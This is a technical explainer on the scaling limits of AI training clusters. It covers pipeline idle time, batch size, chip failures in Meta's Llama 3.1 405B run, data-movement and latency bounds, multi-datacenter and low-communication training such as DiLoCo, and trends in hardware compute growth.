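| Idle time in the pipeline | 0.65 s |
| Exchanges within servers | At least 0.5 s |
| Everything else | Up to 1.6 s |
| Total | 6.2 s |

"Everything else" includes attention, the simple functions between layers, slow chips and any gradient exchange that the chips couldn't overlap with calculation. These effects are hard to predict. *MLSYSIM*, which simulates this training run, uses an efficiency factor of 0.42 to cover what its communication model leaves out, such as inefficient matrix multiplication, uneven work and overheating.

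### Adding chips without enlarging the batch

If Meta had doubled the number of chips and kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens, each copy would have received eight passages instead of 16. The calculating time would have halved, but the idle time in the pipeline would have stayed the same, because it depends on how long one passage takes to move through the stages. The table applies this to other cluster sizes, assuming that everything except the idle time shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of chips.

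| Chips | Passages per copy | Work | Idle time | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 32 | 11.1 s | 0.65 s | 43% |
| 16,384 | 16 | 5.6 s | 0.65 s | 40% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 2.8 s | 0.65 s | 37% |
| 65,536 | 4 | 1.4 s | 0.65 s | 31% |
| 131,072 | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.65 s | 23% |

The estimates for the two smaller clusters are close to the 43% and 41% that Meta reported. With eight times as many chips as Meta used, training would be only 4.6 times as fast. That figure is optimistic, because exchanging gradients would take 0.38 seconds, more than half as long as the work itself. If none of the exchange could overlap with that work, utilisation would fall to 18%. At 262,144 chips, each copy of the model would have only one passage to process, so adding more copies would require splitting passages.

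Engineers can change the layout, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Chu and colleagues considered dropping the pipeline and having each chip fetch the parameters it needs over the network. With one passage per copy, each chip would perform 8,192 operations for every byte it received. An H100 at peak speed can perform about 19,800 in the time its link takes to deliver a byte, so fetching the parameters would take about 2.4 times as long as the arithmetic. Splitting each layer over 16 chips instead of eight would halve the number of pipeline stages and cut the idle time to about 0.15 seconds, but with H100 servers the most frequent exchanges would have to use the slower network between servers. Thinner slices also make the matrix products less efficient. In Meta's tests on about 2,000 chips, splitting layers over four chips instead of eight made training about 10% faster.

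### How large a batch can be

The simplest way to keep more chips busy is to enlarge the batch along with the cluster. Patel and Nishball report benchmarks in which the work grew with the number of chips. For the 405-billion-parameter model, utilisation stayed at about 54% with 16-bit numbers and 43% with 8-bit numbers as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 H100s. For a 70-billion-parameter model, utilisation fell from 54.5% to 53.7% at 16 bits and from 38.1% to 35.5% at 8 bits as the cluster grew from 64 to 2,048 chips. It fell more at 8 bits probably because the arithmetic is faster, which leaves less time for the chips to exchange data while they compute.

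But a larger batch eventually stops helping the model learn. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction for changing the parameters, and a larger sample makes the estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small, reducing it further achieves little. A common approximation for the progress made in one step is:

progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

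Doubling a batch that is one-tenth of the critical size gives about 1.8 times the progress per step, so little of the extra work is wasted, but doubling a batch already at the critical size gives only 1.33 times the progress. The critical size grows during training, because once a model predicts well, it takes more examples to show how to improve it. This is one reason to increase the batch during a run, as Meta did.

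A developer that makes the batch too large can report a high MFU and a high operation count for a model that gained little from the extra operations. MFU counts the operations that the chosen training method requires, even if a smaller batch would have produced the same model with fewer of them.

### Slow chips

Because chips exchange results at every step, one slow chip can delay thousands of others. Suppose each chip runs slowly in one step out of 10,000, at random. In a server of eight chips, fewer than one step in 1,000 would include a slow chip. The share would rise to about 81% of steps in a cluster of 16,384 chips and nearly 100% in a cluster of 100,000.

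Chips can also be slow because they have more work. Meta's training method let tokens draw only on other tokens from the same document, so a chip that received part of one very long document had more attention to calculate than a chip with many short ones. Chu and colleagues found that in training on passages of 131,072 tokens with about 8,000 chips, the slowest chip spent 1.44 times as long calculating as the fastest. Exchanges between chips that shared a passage took 7.6% of the elapsed time, and about two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest chip in the group.

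Meta's training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because higher temperatures around noon affected the chips' clock speeds.

### Failures and restarts

Meta's training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and its log of that period is one of the most detailed public records of failures in a large run. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 unplanned interruptions, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. (Meta's paper gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but the counts it lists add up to 64%.) Software handled nearly all the restarts, and only three required significant human intervention.

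If all 16,384 chips were in use throughout, there was one unplanned interruption for every 2,100 days of chip time, or nearly six years. For the whole cluster, that meant one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour.

Meta lost less than 10% of the elapsed time, or at most about 17 minutes per interruption. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose more than a third of its time if each interruption still took 17 minutes. Larger clusters therefore need faster restarts, spare chips, or training methods that let the rest of the cluster keep training when part of it fails. They also need to save the model often, since a restart repeats the work done since the last saved copy. At 10 bytes per parameter, a copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes about 4 TB. Meta's storage system could write that in about two seconds at its sustained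 speed of 2 TB per second, although thousands of chips writing at once put a heavy load on it.

### Larger clusters and newer chips

Cluster size only partly explains why utilisation was lower in Meta's run on 16,384 chips than in the benchmarks on up to 2,304. Meta also trained the model earlier, with less mature software, and probably gave each chip less work per step. If the example log in NVIDIA's documentation comes from the smallest benchmark cluster, which had 576 chips, each chip in that cluster processed 3.5 times as many tokens per step as each chip in Meta's run.

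A larger cluster is not necessarily slower per chip. A blog post, *The yield rate of large training clusters*, gives a speed of 390 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip for Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family. The post bases its estimates on clusters of 32,000 chips, so this would be almost the same speed per chip as for Llama 3.1 405B on half as many chips. It is about 39% of the H100's 16-bit peak but only 20% of its 8-bit peak. The post attributes the lower rate to mixture-of-experts training with 8-bit numbers.

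NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's Hopper, should reduce some communication losses because NVLink connects 72 of them in a rack instead of eight in a server. Early systems were unreliable, and in August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these GB200 racks. The copper connections that carry NVLink through the rack still failed after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. A GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to do at least 1.6 times as much work to be worth buying.

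Companies have since completed substantial runs on Blackwell systems, including Reflection's training of Beam on 6,144 GB300s. That run recovered from 103 failures in 21.9 days, or one for every 1,300 days of chip time, about 1.6 times the interruption rate per chip in Meta's run. But a GB300 has 2.3 times an H100's peak 16-bit speed, so Beam's cluster had about 30% fewer interruptions than Meta's for the same total peak speed.

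No one has published training runs of the same frontier-scale model on both Hopper and Blackwell chips. The closest comparison is between Beam and DeepSeek-V3, both mixture-of-experts models. Beam's Blackwell chips each performed about 475 × 10^12 FLOP/s when running steadily, 1.4 times the 340 × 10^12 FLOP/s of DeepSeek's H800s, but averaged about 290 × 10^12 FLOP/s over the full 21.9 days. An analyst therefore can't assume that a chip with twice the peak speed will do twice the training work. These figures don't show that Blackwell chips are slower, because the models, software and number formats differed, and DeepSeek may have left some downtime out of its chip-hours.

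### Why efficient training may stop near 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate how far developers could scale up training before moving data became the main constraint. They assume that developers train each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. Training a model with N parameters then takes 120 × N² operations, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as many operations and needs 100 times as many chips to finish in the same three months. If the batch size stays the same, training takes ten times as many steps, so each step must be one-tenth as long. Each step also involves ten times as much arithmetic, but this is spread over 100 times as many chips, so each chip does one-tenth as much work per step.

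Eventually each chip's share becomes too small. A chip multiplies a square piece of a layer, d × d parameters, by the numbers for b tokens. The arithmetic grows with d² × b, while the data it exchanges with other chips grows with d × b and the data it reads from memory grows with d². The piece therefore has to be large enough for the arithmetic to take as long as the network exchange, and b has to be large enough for it to take as long as the reading. For a server with eight H100s, treated as a single chip, d must be about 26,400 and b about 590. The largest model that can be trained efficiently then has this many parameters:

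N = (batch size ÷ layers) × (speed × training time) ÷ (240 × d² × b)

Here speed means multiply-adds per second. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months of training, N is about 12.6 trillion. Training then takes 120 × N², or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Doing this in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s, even at their full 16-bit peak.

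A more detailed simulation gives the same result. In this simulation, the limit is the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Developers could train larger models beyond this limit, but less efficiently. Ten times as many chips would do roughly five times as much work.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Batch size.** The critical batch size is about 4 million tokens for a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and grows with the sixth root of training compute. Since a hundredfold increase in compute only about doubles it, chips run short of work as models grow.
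- **Model shape.** Larger models have more layers as well as wider ones. Layers have to run one after another, so a deep model is harder to split than a wide one.
- **Network.** NVLink connects the eight chips in a server, and InfiniBand connects the servers.
- **Ideal conditions.** Chips never fail, need no recomputation and don't sit idle in the pipeline.

The simulation gives different limits for different hardware. These are for dense models trained for three months:

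| Hardware | Largest efficient training run |
| --- | --- |
| V100 servers | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 servers | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| H100s with delays cut to one-tenth | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100s all connected at NVLink speed | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| H100s with both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

The limit is lower for the H100 than for the A100 because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and network speed did. Mixture-of-experts models have a somewhat higher limit on H100s, 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

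### Why latency sets a harder limit

Extra chips and network links increase how much data a cluster can move per second, but they don't reduce latency, the minimum time each operation takes. On an A100, even a very small matrix product takes about 4.5 microseconds, and an exchange between chips also takes a few microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for the two together.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers. Each layer needs two matrix products in the forward pass and two rounds in the backward pass, one after another, so a step cannot take less than:

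4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion steps of that length fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could process about 7 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train nearly 400 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The training compute would be roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took more than six seconds per step, so latency has almost no effect on current training. Near this limit, however, adding chips would not speed up training.

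Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that latency starts to reduce utilisation at about one-ninth of this limit, or 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Developers might run out of money before reaching that scale, because a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the rental price the paper used, $3.50 per H100-hour.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The assumption about batch size matters most, because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, the simulation's formula gives a critical batch size of about 9 million tokens. Meta used 16.8 million, 1.8 times as many. If developers could use batches 1.8 times the assumed size at every scale, the limit would rise about threefold, to around 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Meta's batch may have exceeded the critical size, but other research also suggests that the critical size is larger than the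 simulation assumes. Epoch AI cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues whose formula gives about 28 million tokens for the amount of data Meta used. With that formula, utilisation starts to fall at 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. A formula from DeepSeek's researchers raises the limit to 3 × 10^33.

The assumption about depth fits Llama 3.1 405B well. A trend that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to older models predicts 120 layers for a model of its size, and it has 126. Few studies have examined how much worse a wider, shallower model would be, so developers may be able to raise the limit by building one. They can also raise it by training for longer. Doubling the training time to six months would quadruple the limit, since it also grows with the square of training time.

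Newer hardware can raise or lower the limit. In the simple formula, the limit falls with the fourth power of a chip's arithmetic speed. It rises with the square of the chip's memory speed, the fourth power of its network speed and the square of the number of chips in each group connected by fast links. A GB200 has roughly 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, 2.4 times its memory speed and the same 400 Gbit/s network link. Chips with these speeds would lower the limit to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in servers of eight, but raise it to about 2 × 10^29 in racks of 72, ten times the limit for H100s. Doubling the network speed as well would raise it another 16-fold, to about where latency starts to matter. The formula probably starts to overestimate the limit before then, because the full simulation gives only 4 × 10^29 FLOP even when NVLink connects every H100.

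Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their simple estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. Actual utilisation is also lower than their model allows. The H100s training Llama 3.1 405B ran at about 56% of the 720 × 10^12 FLOP/s that each can sustain. This is below their 80% standard, even though the run used only a five-hundredth of the training compute at their limit. Their figures are best read as the point where even a well-designed run would lose efficiency.

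They consider failures manageable and leave them out, but failures could become a serious problem well before latency does. If 2.6 million H100s failed as often as Meta's did, there would be an unplanned interruption about every 70 seconds. A cluster that stopped completely for each one would make almost no progress.

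## Where one cluster ends when a run spans several sites

When a site runs out of power or space, a developer can train a model at several sites at once. The total computation is the sum of the operations at each site, but the size of the cluster depends on which sites an analyst includes in it. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, expected four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Three of the campuses are about 15 miles from each other and the fourth is about 50 miles away, so an analyst could count them as one cluster or as four.

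### Four possible boundaries

Pilz and colleagues had to choose a boundary for their dataset of AI supercomputers, and considered four. The table applies each to Google's campuses.

| Boundary | Google's four campuses | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One building | At least four systems | Splits up neighbouring buildings that share a fast network |
| One campus | Four systems | Reports seldom say where a campus ends |
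| A fixed distance, such as 2 or 5 miles | Four systems | The exact location of most systems is unknown |
| No limit, if the system can train large models | Possibly one system | Owners almost never publish details of their networks |

They chose the campus, mostly because they could apply it to the information companies publish. They also included campuses whose networks might be too slow for large training runs, since upgrading a network usually costs only 10% to 20% as much as the whole system. They could not tell whether each of 20 entries covered one campus or several, and they judged that another eight probably spanned several sites. They left such entries out of their trends. Some Chinese "computing zones" pose the same problem because they report a single total for several campuses.

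With this definition, the dataset can't show that a developer used two supercomputers for one training run. Pilz and colleagues say they would need to know the speed of the links between sites to judge which systems could work together.

### A legal definition of a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the department set its own criteria, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

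- **Location.** The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- **Network.** Data centre links of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines.
- **Speed.** Their theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The clause did not specify a number format. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but only about 51,000 at 8 bits. If the "theoretical maximum" included sparsity, about 25,000 would have been enough at 8 bits.

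The location condition mattered most for companies with several sites. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have had 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits in total, but only 7.9 × 10^19 at each site. It could have argued that it had no cluster to report, even if it used both sites to train one model.

Another clause covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. It provisionally treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster in a single data centre with the same network and speed. Splitting the training across sites might therefore have taken a model outside the definition, however many operations it used.

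President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The European and Californian thresholds count a model's total operations, so they don't depend on where the chips are.

### The link two sites need

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example, although Meta trained it in one building. Suppose that Meta had divided its 16,384 chips between two sites and used data parallelism between them. Each site would first add up the gradients from its own copies of the model, so only one set of sums would have to cross the link in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 810 GB per step. With a new step every 6 seconds, the link needs a speed of:

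810 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 6 s ≈ 1.1 Tbit/s each way

This assumes that data can flow throughout the step, but most of the gradients become available only during the backward pass, and the chips need the result before they can finish the next step. Sending everything within one second would require 6.5 Tbit/s. That is still only about a thousandth of the combined speed of the chips' network links. A single pair of optical fibres can carry about 51 Tbit/s with standard equipment.

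The distance between sites adds little delay. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through fibre, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes about 10 milliseconds, less than 0.2% of a 6-second training step.

Tensor parallelism between the sites would be far slower. Each chip in Meta's layout takes part in about 500 tensor-parallel exchanges per step, so a 5-millisecond delay in each one would add 2.5 seconds to the step even if the link had unlimited capacity. Developers therefore use the links between sites for data parallelism or, in some cases, pipeline parallelism.

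### What companies say they have done

Google said it trained the first Gemini models, including Gemini Ultra, across several sites. It grouped its TPU v4 chips into units of 4,096 and used data parallelism between the units, combining their updates at every step. OpenAI has confirmed it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, and Pilz and colleagues list both companies among those that have trained large models across campuses. These statements don't specify how much speed the developers lost by linking sites. An analyst who estimates the size of a run from satellite images of one site, as outsiders partly did for GPT-4.5, may therefore be counting only some of the chips.

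Microsoft has described a network between its data centres that would support training across distant regions. In 2025, its executive Scott Guthrie put the network's capacity at up to 400 Tbit/s. A link with that capacity between two sites could carry the 810 GB in about 16 milliseconds, but Guthrie may have meant the total capacity of the whole network. Either way, the figure is what the equipment can carry, not a speed measured during a training run.

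### What companies have measured

In a direct comparison published in 2025, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The MFU was 51% at one site and 49% across two, a relative loss of about 4%. The measured round trip took 21 milliseconds, roughly twice the ideal time, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

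The software exchanged gradients in three stages. First, the chips within each site combined their gradients, and each chip kept one part of the total. The sites then exchanged these parts over the long link, and finally the chips within each site shared the results. NVIDIA also split the data into pieces so that the chips could send some while still calculating others.

This is good evidence that 1,000 km between sites need not slow training much. Two years ago, Patel and colleagues expected ordinary synchronous training, in which every copy of the model waits for the combined update, to struggle with the 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts. But 43 milliseconds is under 1% of a 6-second step, and NVIDIA's small slowdown suggests that data parallelism can tolerate such delays.

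The result may not hold for much larger clusters. With 100,000 chips and the same batch, each step would take about one-thirtieth of the time, while the gradients would stay the same size. NVIDIA was also testing software that it promotes to customers, and did not report the speed of the link.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained across several buildings at a much larger scale, with jobs on about 100,000 GPUs since Llama 4. About 11% of the network traffic passed between buildings. Latency for the slowest 1% of messages was 85 microseconds or more between buildings, compared with 40 within a building. Li and colleagues describe GPU utilisation as high but don't give a figure. The buildings were fairly close together, at the lower end of a range from tens to hundreds of kilometres.

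For longer distances, Meta relied on experiments with up to 128 H100s and on simulations. Engineers added spools of fibre up to 500 km long between clusters and switched off some of the links to reduce capacity. The best way to divide the work depended on the model:

- **Dense model.** When the link could carry only one-sixteenth of the traffic that the chips could send, putting data parallelism between the clusters was 28% faster than putting pipeline parallelism there.
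- **Mixture-of-experts model.** With 128 experts and the same restriction, pipeline parallelism between the clusters was 49% faster.

Data parallelism has to exchange gradients for every parameter, including those of experts that process few of the tokens. Pipeline parallelism sends only the intermediate results for each token, which don't grow with the number of experts. Two models that take the same number of operations to train can therefore need very different bandwidth between sites. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, and with data parallelism the gradients of all of them have to cross the link.

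The speed of an exchange also depends on how the software organises it. In one simulated layout, updates passed around a ring of 1,024 GPUs, so the delay between buildings repeatedly slowed the exchange. Steps became much longer when that delay reached 1 millisecond, the delay over about 200 km of fibre. NVIDIA's three-stage exchange avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues also found that Meta's networks lost packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within buildings, and chips have to wait while lost data is sent again.

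### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a far larger, hypothetical example. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect data centres built beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the data centres would run about 3.7 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips on 10 GW. At 30% of their peak 8-bit throughput, the chips could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

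The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI wants the exchange between sites to add no more than 5% to each step, or about a quarter of a second.

At 16 bits each, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A connection of 6 Pbit/s, or 6,000 Tbit/s, between neighbouring sites would carry them in about 190 milliseconds. The signal's journey around the ring takes another 24, for a total of just under 220. The required connection is 30 times as fast as MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, but the fibre would still be cheap compared with everything it connects:

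| Item | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $0.29 billion |
| Optical switches at 23 sites | $0.12 billion |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of AI chips | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.5% to the cost of building the data centres. If this is roughly right, the power available at one site does not set a firm limit on the size of a training run.

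The estimate depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3. With batches of that size, the steps in Epoch AI's example would take 0.27 seconds, barely longer than the exchange. Faster links could shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain and take up 9% of each step.

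The design also has practical drawbacks. Each added link can fail, and the owner would need permits in many states. A future training method might also need so much communication that it only works on one campus. Smaller sites would be easier to connect to the electricity grid, though. In the United States, connection requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest campuses they can and link distant ones only when they have no better option.

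### Training with fewer exchanges

NVIDIA's test and the 23-site design both combine gradients at every step, so apart from small rounding differences they should produce the same model as a single site. Developers with only ordinary internet connections can't do this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with gradients combined at every step would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed.

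DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes exchanges much rarer. A node can be a whole data centre or a single computer, as long as it can hold a copy of the model:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for up to about 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
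4. The nodes average these changes and use the average to update the shared starting point.
5. Every node receives the new parameters and repeats the process.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the Llama example would need an average bandwidth of 2.2 Gbit/s instead of 1.1 Tbit/s. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't give quite the same result as training one copy on all the data.

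Later methods reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, and sends each number in only 4 bits. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. MuLoCo combines several of these ideas with a newer method for adjusting parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) extends the approach to training that must withstand failures.

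A small experiment in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) illustrates the trade-off. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity, 2 nodes | Perplexity, 4 nodes | Data exchanged, 2 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange every step | 34.13 | 34.12 | 200,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.35 | 33.33 | 94 GB |
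| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.37 | 35.99 | 24 GB |
| The paper's own method, every 128 steps | 35.48 | 35.48 | 7 GB |

Most of the low-communication results are slightly worse than those from exchanging at every step, but DiLoCo with four nodes does better. The 2,000-fold reduction in traffic looks exaggerated. Exchanging 128 times less often should reduce traffic by a factor of 128, so the setups probably differed in other ways too.

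### When equal FLOP does not mean equal training

Epoch AI concludes from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues that using DiLoCo with eight nodes instead of one is like losing a third of the training compute. In other words, the developer needs about 1.5 times as many operations for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, the penalty for n nodes would be:

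extra compute factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

This gives 1.14 for two nodes, 2.25 for 64 and about 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation to 10,000 nodes naive.

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on eight nodes this way. The model would be about as good as one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP at a single site, but only the first run would exceed the European Union's threshold. Both counts correctly measure the arithmetic performed, but the larger one doesn't indicate a better model. An analyst could divide the larger count by 1.5, but the right factor probably also depends on the model, the number of steps between exchanges and how much the nodes compress their updates.

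The problem has so far affected only small models. By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its nodes alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of exchanging updates, so they spent about 84% of the time calculating. INTELLECT-1's benchmark results were similar to those of a conventionally trained model that used about as much compute. This suggests its penalty was modest, although a single comparison is weak evidence.

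The biggest network Epoch AI found, Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and was training a model with 72 billion parameters. At that speed, it could perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, not far below the European threshold. Such a network has no single building for satellites to photograph and may use many types of chip, so outsiders must rely on what its organisers publish.

Leading developers have less reason to accept a penalty, because they can afford fast links. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the training result unchanged, to avoid complicating the work of Meta's model developers.

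### Why reinforcement-learning attempts travel easily

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites than ordinary training. Chips that generate attempts need a recent copy of the model and some tasks, and they send back text, about 40 KB for an attempt of 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token. These chips don't have to exchange gradients with other sites, and one attempt doesn't depend on another.

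The larger transfer is the updated model, which is 810 GB at 16 bits for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A site that received an update every ten minutes would need about 11 Gbit/s, a hundredth of the speed in the two-site example. The site can keep working while each update arrives, because developers often let the chips generate attempts with a version that is two to five updates old.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes generated attempts, and they used about four times as much compute as the training nodes, which adjusted the parameters. An analyst who counted only the training nodes would have found about a fifth of the total.

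The same mistake is possible with larger developers. If Reflection had put the chips that generated attempts for Beam at another site, the training site would have held only about 2,100 of the roughly 10,500 chips.

### Which measures need a boundary

An analyst can count operations or chip time without deciding where a cluster ends, as long as they find all the sites. If the sites use different chips, the analyst has to convert each site's chip-hours to operations separately. If a developer split a batch equally between 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s, the H100s would finish in less than a third of the time the A100s took and then sit idle. The 20,000 chips would reach at most 48% of their combined 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's 23-site design avoids this by giving each site a share of the batch proportional to its speed.

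| Measure | Can sites be added? | What else the analyst needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute in FLOP | Yes | Whether the sites combined updates at every step |
| Chip-hours | Yes, after conversion for chip type and utilisation | Whether other sites generated data or attempts |
| Total capacity of a company or country | Yes | Which chips are running |
| Power capacity | Yes | The PUE of each site |
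| Size of the largest cluster | Only within a stated boundary | Which buildings count, and how fast the links are |
| Largest run a company could do | Only if the links are fast enough | The model's parameter count and the time per step |

A ranking of data centres may therefore not show which company could train the largest model. Google's four campuses, for example, would appear separately in Epoch AI's list. The company with the largest single site could have less computing power available for one run than a rival that has linked several smaller sites.

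## How pooled compute compares with historical hardware trends

Published growth rates for computing power range from about 1.2-fold to fivefold a year. They differ mainly because they measure different things, such as a single chip, a dollar's worth of chips, the largest machine or the largest training run.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
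| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | One chip | 1.41× | 2 years |
| 16-bit speed, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | One chip | 1.62× | 1.43 years |
| Memory speed, same GPUs | One chip | 1.23× | 3.41 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, same GPUs | One dollar at launch prices | 1.41× | 2 years |
| Speed per dollar, AI chips sold since 2023 | One dollar at 2025 values | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Leader of the Top500 list, 1994–2023 | One machine, 64-bit numbers | 1.45× | 1.87 years |
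| Ten leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | One campus, 16-bit numbers | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest training runs, 2018–2024 | One model | 4.2× | 6 months |

Ten years of growth at the rate of Moore's law gives a 32-fold increase, compared with about 9,500-fold at the rate for AI clusters and about 1.7 million-fold at the rate for training runs. A cluster's computing power can grow faster than a single chip's because its owner can buy more chips as well as better ones. The total compute used in a training run can grow faster still because the developer can also run it for longer.

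### Transistors and speed per chip

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double every two years. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, not the chip's speed. For decades, speed rose along with transistor counts because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip use more power. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, and designers have since relied more on performing many operations at once.

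Del Sozzo and colleagues measured speed directly. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each property:

value = a × e^(b × years)

If b is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of speed, the annual growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ b. For 16-bit speed, b is about 0.48, so speed grew 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years. The fastest chip of each year improved by 69% a year and doubled in speed every 1.32 years. Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster than that in the late 1990s.

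Part of this growth came from one-time hardware changes. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the older ones. They find that adding 16-bit circuits and then Tensor Cores made the best chips roughly ten times faster. Without that gain, growth over the 18 years would have averaged about 48% a year instead of 69%.

Individual chips have also become bigger and more expensive. NVIDIA's leading GPU drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and launch prices rose by 15% a year across the range and 23% a year for the best chips. Since 2024, NVIDIA has built its main GPUs from two dies (pieces of silicon) that work as one, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count each pair as a single GPU. A GB200 chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but only about 1.3 times as fast per die. Some of the apparent progress in chips therefore comes from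 pooling two dies in one GPU.

Memory speed has grown much more slowly, by 23% a year across all the GPUs and 30% a year for the best ones. This is even with high-bandwidth memory, which more than doubled the top speed when NVIDIA adopted it in 2016. At the rates for all the GPUs, arithmetic would become about 127 times as fast over ten years, but memory only about eight times as fast. A chip would then have to perform about 17 times as many operations on each byte it reads to stay fully occupied. Peak arithmetic speed therefore increasingly overstates progress in work that depends on memory, such as generating text for a few users at a time.

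### Why other estimates of chip progress differ

Epoch AI's studies from 2023 and 2024 found that chip speed grew by 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 28% for 32-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth, at 62% and 51%. They say the results differ because Epoch AI included all of its roughly 170 devices from several makers in the trend, even types that few AI developers use, and because it fitted separate trends to ordinary circuits and to Tensor Cores.

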